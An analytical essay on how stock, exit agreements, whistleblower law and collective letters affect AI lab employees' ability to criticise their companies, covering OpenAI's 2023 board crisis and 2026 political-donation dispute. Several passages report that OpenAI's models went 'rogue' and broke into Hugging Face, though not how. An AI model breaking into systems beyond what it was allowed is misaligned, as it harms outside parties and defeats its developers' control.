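Two commenters on Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether such letters are useful. One argued that employee letters work when they pressure management, as the November 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff to its board did, and that this letter would fail because it tried to change US foreign policy. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act.

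The government's response has so far been inconsistent. Within days of the letter, President Trump floated further controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that by late September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The break-in had alarmed officials as well as employees, so it is hard to attribute even his first response to the letter.

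The labs have moved further. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped rivals would do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October he took them through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. But Altman was already talking about the need to slow down on the day the letter appeared, so the letter may have made his position easier to defend without changing it.

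The letter also showed signatories each other's views. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would create "common knowledge". An engineer at Google may privately want a slowdown but assume that nobody at OpenAI does. Once both have signed, each knows what the other thinks and knows that the other knows it too. As with "We Will Not Be Divided", this shared knowledge could help the labs coordinate even if the government did nothing.

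### What can the letters show about equity?

Suppose an employee has $4 million in stock and her lab may pause training for six months. If only her lab pauses, customers move to its competitors and the share price falls by 20%, which costs her $800,000. If every lab pauses, no competitor gets ahead, the price falls by 4% and she loses $160,000. On financial grounds alone, she would prefer that every lab pause.

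Suppose instead that she owns no stock and cares only about preventing a disaster. If six labs are equally likely to cause one, a pause by her lab alone removes at most a sixth of the danger during those six months, and less if the others speed up to win its customers. A pause by all six removes far more. She would still prefer the common pause, so she could sign the same letter with either motive.

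A signature reveals little about the person who signed. Amodei, whose stake was worth about $20 billion when Anthropic listed, signed the same text as Jacob Coxon, who resigned two months later, before any of his equity had vested.

An employee who cared only about her shares would presumably prefer no pause at all. But the request is weak evidence that the signatories cared about more than their shares, because they asked only for tools that governments might never use, which costs shareholders almost nothing today. A shareholder might well also prefer predictable rules for everyone to sudden orders that hit only her company, and the government was already restricting individual labs with little warning. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

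Critics quickly suspected a commercial motive. The Next Web reported their charge that the big labs were "incumbents lobbying to raise the drawbridge behind them", and added that nobody had proved it. Whether pacing would protect the leading labs depends on whom it restricts, which the letter doesn't specify. If it freezes everyone in their current position, the leaders stay ahead, and their shareholders may do well. If it slows only the most advanced models, smaller companies and Chinese labs can catch up, and shareholders in the leading labs lose.

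Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised a different objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is somewhat persuasive against Amodei, who can slow down a lab, but much less so against an ordinary engineer. Even Amodei could reply that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful competitors. That may be true, though the argument also serves the interests of Anthropic's shareholders.

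Choices that burden one company alone would be better evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its own model training, according to Axios. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its competitors, although Amodei also asked governments to require the same of them.

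Giving evaluators access burdens a lab much less than slowing down does, however, and Amodei left it to companies and governments to agree on limits to the speed of progress. He argued that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both shareholders and people worried about a race would want that.

An anonymous survey could separate the two motives better than another letter. Researchers could ask employees how much stock they own and whether they would support a six-month pause by their own lab if the others refused. An employee with no shares might still say no because she thought a lone pause would do little good, so researchers would also have to ask how much safer she expected the pause to make the world.

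## What does it cost an employee to leave and speak out?

An employee who signs an open letter keeps her job and her equity, at least if her employer approves of the letter. Resigning can cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and she loses most of this even if she never speaks publicly. Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff who wanted to remain free to criticise the company also risked losing equity they had already earned.

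### What a leaver gives up

Suppose an engineer has 40,000 stock units that vest over four years, and resigns after two, when a share is worth $30. She loses 20,000 unvested units, worth $600,000. If she has already sold 4,000 shares in a tender offer, she still has 16,000 vested units, worth $480,000 on paper.

An employee who leaves a private company can't easily sell the shares she still holds. She has to wait for another tender offer and hope the company lets former staff take part on fair terms. A company may treat people worse after they leave, as OpenAI did when it set stricter tender limits for some former staff.

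Options can be harder to keep. Many companies give leavers only 90 days to buy the shares. With 20,000 vested options at an exercise price of $10, the engineer would need $200,000 in cash, and might owe tax on a $400,000 gain before she could sell any shares.

A stock-market listing gives a company less control over vested shares, because former employees can sell them after the lockup without anyone's permission. Anthropic's staff have therefore become somewhat freer to leave since November 2026, although those with large unvested grants still have a strong reason to stay.

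People who leave can also lose future work. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a rival at once. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported that Jan Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he resigned from OpenAI. But a researcher who thinks nobody should be building these systems would rule out rival labs too, and so gives up some of the best-paid jobs in her field.

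### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign exit agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post. A non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and they also had to keep the agreement itself secret. In 2019 the company added a threat to their vested equity, and under papers that Vox obtained in May 2024, anyone who didn't sign within 60 days would lose it. Employees who signed got nothing new in return and only kept equity they had already earned.

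In two cases the exit papers expired after only seven days. When one former employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, OpenAI repeated the deadline. After another refused to sign the first version and took legal advice, the company changed its threat and said he could keep his equity but could never sell it in a tender offer unless he signed. OpenAI's shares had no public market, so this could have made his equity worthless to him for years, while the company could still truthfully say it hadn't taken anything back.

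The founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity let OpenAI reduce a fired employee's vested equity to zero and gave it full discretion over who could sell in tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Under such terms, the engineer with 40,000 units would lose $600,000 of unvested units by resigning, whatever she said afterwards, which discourages her from leaving. She would risk the other $480,000 only if she insisted on her right to criticise the company, so she also has a reason to stay quiet after she leaves.

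Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. When LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that donors compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably made up about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 left.

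Kokotajlo didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to stay free to criticise it later. He wrote that he wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. Another user asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. A third answered that people who have signed such agreements with a major lab probably shouldn't lead AI safety or policy work. That seems right for policy jobs at least, since the public can't tell whether someone who doesn't criticise a company approves of it or has secretly agreed to stay quiet.

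### The reversal

Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the founding papers, dated April 2023. The signature shows that he approved the document containing the clauses, though not that he had read them.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he had expected to lose.

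Many former employees still said nothing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and initially found only five who had publicly reported their release. A former employee gave a possible reason in the comments. OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they asked the company for permission before telling anyone.

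Other pressures may have done more than fear for their equity to keep people quiet. Another commenter, who had moved from OpenAI to the AI testing group METR, had sold all their OpenAI shares a year earlier and couldn't recall a decision that the threat of financial penalties had affected. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because these cover anything an employee saw at work. They added that labs can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and that many researchers prefer to look like neutral experts. This is one person's account, but it suggests that ending equity threats removes only one of several reasons for silence.

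Confidentiality also makes public warnings less convincing. When the open letter "A Right to Warn" appeared in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had little evidence or had promised not to share it.

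### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. The SEC enforces US investor-protection law, and its rules forbid stopping anyone from reporting a possible violation of that law.

According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. The lawyers say staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the unlawful agreements secret, and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make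 it tell current and former staff about their rights.

The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised contracts and details of any SEC investigations. No outcome of the complaint seems to be public.

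The SEC still enforces the rule at least occasionally. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). OpenAI's accusers had objected to a similar term.

### Did other labs have similar terms?

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but says it never tied them to vested equity. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had put them in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It decided this conflicted with its mission and began removing them that June. It also let everyone who had signed one say so, even if their agreement had forbidden it. But it said it would still honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

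OpenAI's leavers stood to lose pay they had already earned, which is a much larger loss than refusing severance, an extra payment that a company offers to some leavers. Refusing it leaves a person no poorer than before. The secrecy was a fault at both OpenAI and Anthropic, however, since outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval. Critics of Anthropic, citing former staff, say some of its agreements explicitly forbade people to mention the agreements themselves.

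Less is known about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Alphabet commented on the LessWrong post that Alphabet's contract contained only a "way more normal" time-limited non-solicitation clause. A threat like OpenAI's would also have less force at Google or Meta, where staff can sell most of their stock soon after it vests.

As of late 2026, OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer contain non-disparagement clauses. McCandlish says Anthropic's standard agreements no longer do either. Negotiated settlements can still include such clauses, and former employees remain bound by confidentiality obligations.

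### What people said when they left

Six departures since 2024 show how much public resignations can differ.

| Person | Left | Main concern | Request | Equity on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Staff should take AGI more seriously | Not known |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | No lab, and no government, is ready for AGI | Faster government action and better-funded agencies | Not known |
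| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble | Labs should be candid about the regulation they need | Not known |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | ChatGPT advertising could manipulate users | Funding that neither manipulates nor excludes people | Not known |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | The world faces several connected crises | No specific policy | Not known |
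| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing towards superintelligence | Colleagues should call for different conditions | None in Anthropic, some in OpenAI |

Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) covered his resignation, his appeal to his remaining colleagues and the end of the team. He asked for a change of culture rather than a law, and then did similar research at Anthropic. He presumably gave up unvested OpenAI equity and received Anthropic equity, which has since risen greatly in value. His resignation was still a risk, because nobody could have counted on that rise in 2024.

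In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave financial conflicts of interest as one reason to leave. He had advised OpenAI's leaders on how to prepare for AGI, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry. He also expected policymakers to take his warnings more seriously once they could no longer dismiss them as hype. Still, he called OpenAI's limits on publishing reasonable in principle, though too tight for him, and thought most people offered a job there should take it. Leaving ends the salary and the pressure from colleagues, but a former employee who keeps vested shares still has part of the conflict of interest.

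Hitzig made the most concrete complaint. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and she worried about advertising based on the intimate things people tell a chatbot, though she didn't object to advertising as such. Her concern was awkward for shareholders because limits on targeted advertising would directly reduce what OpenAI could earn from its users. By comparison, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* described the warning from Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, as vague.

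Coxon left Anthropic with none of its equity, but Axios reported that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. In theory he could profit if his warning sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI. This is an unlikely motive, because he criticised both companies and said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the race would eventually force it to.

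Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two senior colleagues supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. As with *Pacing the Frontier*, large shareholdings don't seem to have kept senior staff quiet.

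### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In their brief, they argued that OpenAI was abandoning its non-profit mission by planning to become a fully for-profit company. All twelve, including Kokotajlo and Adler, gave their names. Under the old exit agreements, such a filing could have put their equity at risk.

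Speaking out could still cost at least one former OpenAI employee money, though only by lowering the value of his equity. Todor Markov told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. In a declaration to the court, he also accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI didn't comment directly on that allegation, but said its non-profit would remain in place.

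Markov's statement is unusually good evidence that someone can own a lot of stock and still oppose what would raise its price. However, he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that also pays its staff partly in equity, so damage to OpenAI might have benefited him there. Still, he couldn't have known that a gain at Anthropic would make up for the loss.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its non-profit would keep control of the restructured company. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the change. The brief was therefore at most a small part of the pressure.

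### Do leavers ask for stricter rules than stayers?

These cases don't clearly show that people who leave ask for more than those who stay, as we would expect if jobs and unvested shares held people back. Leike asked for a different culture, Brundage for better-funded agencies, and Sharma for no particular rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's serving chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". According to Nolan, Pachocki favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules that could slow every company.

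The dates explain part of this, because concern rose throughout the industry between 2024 and 2026. It is fairer to compare people who spoke in the same week, such as Coxon and Hubinger. Both agreed that AI could kill everyone and that nobody had a plan to prevent it, but they disagreed about their employer. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

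Hubinger's job and equity could have made him more charitable towards Anthropic. He may also have known the company better than Coxon, who had been there for four months. People who think their employer is doing its best also have less reason to leave, so those who stay would be more charitable than those who leave even if money influenced no one.

Public resignations are also a poor sample of all resignations. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Only a few had publicly criticised the company. The others may have objected in private, signed an agreement, or found a better job.

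Employees who say nothing when they leave may speak out later, so an early count of critics can be too low. William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. By June he had signed "A Right to Warn", and in 2025 he joined the court brief.

### What does the law protect?

California's SB 53 has protected some lab staff since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk narrowly, as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or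 more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

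SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, lists that law and a New York one as laws under which fired staff could sue over AI safety concerns. Unlike the California law, the New York one also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety when no law has been broken.

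None of this gives employees a general right to go to the press. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and SB 53 wouldn't have given him that freedom. It also doesn't compensate employees for the unvested shares they lose if they resign in protest.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the country who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about AI-related lawbreaking or dangers, and it would stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, and Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) carries a banner asking readers to petition for it. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress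 meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

An employee who is protected from dismissal may also still lose millions of dollars if she exposes a serious flaw and her stock falls. Of these measures, only the SEC's reward programme could make up for such a loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a lab had to pay $100 million for misleading investors about its safety tests, the employee who reported it could receive at least $10 million. A 20% fall in the share price would cost the average Anthropic employee about $3.5 million.

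She couldn't count on an SEC award, though. Debevoise reports that the SEC paid whistleblowers $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in previous years. The programme also covers only violations of securities law, so it offers nothing to an employee who warns about a danger her company has already disclosed to investors.

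## How much can staff change their employer's course from inside?

An employee who resigns alone loses her unvested equity and rarely changes what her lab does. A threat to resign can achieve more, because managers don't know how many colleagues would follow her. OpenAI's staff have twice publicly pressured the company's leaders. In November 2023 they made the board bring back Sam Altman days after it fired him. In 2026 some of them challenged their own executives over ties to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that supports light AI regulation.

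### Where the leverage comes from

Frontier labs can't build better models without highly specialised researchers, and there are very few good ones. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs also let these researchers post fairly freely on X, where they criticise rivals and sometimes their own company's strategy. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

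Rival employers make the threat to leave believable. Hirschman observed that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could easily go elsewhere. If a researcher would lose $3 million of unvested stock by resigning, but a rival lab offers her $3 million of its own stock, leaving costs her little. A colleague with the same unvested stock whom no rival wants to hire would lose the whole amount, and the colleague's manager probably knows that.

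Equity can make staff more or less independent of their employer. An engineer who has banked $2 million from a tender offer can live without a salary for years, so she can risk annoying her employer, but her unvested shares give her a reason not to. Curi notes that some top researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, which weaken that reason. A lab that attracts people with faster vesting therefore also makes it easier for them to object.

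Most lab employees have far less leverage than the scientists Curi describes, because the company could replace any one of them. To have influence, they need to act in large groups, which get harder to assemble as a company grows. The 730 people who threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023 were nearly its whole staff. The same number would be about 7% of the 10,473 people who listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026.

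### Five days in November 2023

On the night of Thursday 16 November 2023, Altman got a text from an OpenAI co-founder. By noon the next day he had learned that the board was firing him, according to a timeline from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had about a minute's notice, according to Neuron Makers, a self-published history.

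The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Brockman later recalled staff streaming out of the office, cancelling their Thanksgiving plans and crowding into back gardens around the Bay Area to decide what to do (Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*). Over the weekend, hundreds of them posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

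By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft had announced a new AI research team under Altman. OpenAI's employees then wrote to the directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing" the company and threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

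*OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reports about 700 signatures, nearly 90% of the company. Allwork.Space (2023) gave a later count of more than 730, which would be about 94%, and Brockman remembered about 95%.

Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats to Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) concludes that the threat of losing so many employees ended the crisis. Microsoft had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and the head of Salesforce had offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay.

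The directors had the formal power to refuse the staff's demands. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company, and investors and employees had agreed that its founding charter came before their own financial stakes. But if nearly all the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have been left with a company that couldn't do much.

### Why did almost everyone sign?

Many of the signatories had money at stake. Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a share sale earlier that year. Abrams and Williams wrote in their newsletter that the deal was "essentially dead" once Altman had gone. After he returned, OpenAI went ahead with the deal and completed it in early 2024.

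Suppose an employee held units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation, and expected them to become worthless if the board held firm and her colleagues left. If her signature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, it was worth $2,000 to her, for a minute's work. That is a far better return than an ordinary political donation. Olson expected large groups to have trouble acting together, but each employee here had a lot to gain and risked almost nothing by signing. Nobody had to resign unless the board refused, and Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who resigned.

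Refusing to sign became riskier as the list grew. Someone who stayed after hundreds of colleagues left would have owned part of a company with few staff. If Altman returned instead, he could easily have worked out who hadn't signed, since there were only 40 or 50 of them. People who signed early, when the outcome was uncertain, probably cared more about the result than those who signed last.

Employees could also have had good non-financial reasons to sign. Many liked Altman and thought he ran the company well. They complained that the board had given no specific examples of his alleged dishonesty and had negotiated in bad faith. Even someone with no equity might object to working for directors who fired the chief executive and wouldn't explain why.

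The directors had more evidence than they shared. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and had considered removing him for at least a year. Staff hadn't seen the memo, which was the board's main evidence, when they demanded that the directors resign. Sutskever also testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way, so the board had planned it without a realistic idea of how they would react.

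Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that employees had several motives for joining the revolt. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, while others loved their team, cared about the work or didn't want to lose their jobs. Many had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. She added that people were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner had lost her board seat in the dispute, which gives her a reason to play down Altman's popularity, but her explanation is consistent with some employees having supported him sincerely.

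The tender offer can't have been everyone's reason for signing. OpenAI had hired quickly, and recent recruits could have sold little or nothing in the sale, yet most of them must have signed, since more than 90% of the company did. They still held units that would become valuable if the company survived. Money, loyalty and fear of standing out were all reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter how much each mattered. Money probably added signatures, but it probably didn't create the support for Altman.

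The result still matters for safety, because OpenAI had designed its board to resist financial pressure. In the same newsletter, Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said she hoped people wouldn't conclude that strong board oversight was bad. She thought such a board needed protection from outside pressure. In this case, much of the pressure came from people inside the company whose pay depended on its valuation.

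Some safety staff came to see the revolt as a defeat. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about OpenAI's changing culture before the crisis, and that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety helped him make up his mind. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the following May. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure that month and suggested that OpenAI was sowing division among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). The employees who won in 2023 were therefore partly different people from those who objected to company policy in 2026.

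### The dispute over Leading the Future

OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that it wouldn't copy Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in a memo that employees could support whomever they liked, but he told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its own political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Brockman, OpenAI's president, had the same freedom and had donated to Leading the Future as a private individual. Many outsiders had trouble telling his politics from the company's.

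*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that many employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation. They were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In May they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's connection to the super PAC, according to one employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

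On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a public statement, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that it did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. It added that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and urged groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent.

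Staff who had complained seemed fairly pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff who assumed the group represented OpenAI.

Transformer argued that the statement left out important facts. Lehane had advised on creating Leading the Future, and people in AI policy believed he had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. In early May, Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated non-profit Build American AI, had also written that four entities funded him and that OpenAI was "just one of them".

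OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI ever funded any of these groups, and OpenAI says Lehane has no current involvement. Leamer may have counted Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, as OpenAI's money. But if a senior person in the network confused the two, employees had good reason to ask for a clearer separation.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had given $25 million of the promised $50 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The change of plan became public only when The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September.

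By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had gone further and given more than $215,000 to the rival group Guardrails Alliance, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Sneha Revanur, who runs the policy group Encode, thought the gifts showed that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders. She may be right, but seven donors are too few to show how free other employees felt.

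OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. It dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Later, it backed an independent auditing bill in California at the last minute. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring this about. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions were ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it was advancing.

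Leading the Future and its affiliate, Build American AI, moved in the same direction soon afterwards. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after Illinois lawmakers had passed it. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, though it had spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, the law's main author. If OpenAI has no influence over the network, OpenAI and the network may both have been responding to the same political shift.

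### Did executives yield to staff or to the public?

Brockman's words are the best evidence that staff mattered. He was writing to employees and described the effect on them as the problem. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

Yildirim puts more weight on public anger. Voters had turned against AI and data centres, and about a hundred Democratic campaign workers wrote to their party's leaders urging them to refuse money from Leading the Future. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and by September the company was calling for stricter rules alongside Anthropic and backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs. But Brockman wrote his message in June, before the break-in and the campaign workers' letter. Those events might explain why he didn't change his mind, but not why he stopped giving.

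The dates also make it less certain that staff forced Brockman to stop. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but it hadn't arrived by the end of March, weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Employees may have been complaining by then, or Brockman may have had doubts of his own. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

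OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end the argument between its president and its researchers, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had announced its confidential filing for a stock-market listing a few days before Brockman's message. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that political donations by top executives can seriously endanger a company, and that boards should consider the damage to its reputation. No participant has said that the listing influenced Brockman.

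Staff pressure seems to explain the June statement better than public opinion does, because the statement matched almost exactly what employees had asked Lehane for. Public opinion probably had more to do with the change on state laws. People close to the labs told Curi that as the backlash grew and incidents drew attention, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it rather than just resist it. A company that cared only about its shareholders might well do the same.

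OpenAI said it was responding to its own technology. That is plausible for the California bill if, as seems likely, the company endorsed it after the Hugging Face break-in. It is less convincing for the Illinois bill, which OpenAI endorsed before the break-in. The spokesperson didn't mention any discovery that had changed the company's mind that spring.

Pressure from staff and pressure from the public also strengthen each other. If a donation makes a company unpopular, its researchers hear about it from friends, journalists and the people they are trying to hire. Executives who then cancel the donation to keep their researchers happy are partly responding to the public.

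Staff won less in 2026 than in 2023. They got a clearer statement. Leading the Future lost a donation but had plenty of other money. Nobody lost their job over the affair. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman became more involved at every level of the company during the summer, as other senior executives left. Lehane still sets out OpenAI's political position. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in a memo about the 2028 election, he suggested support for a ban on new data centres could age as badly as the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

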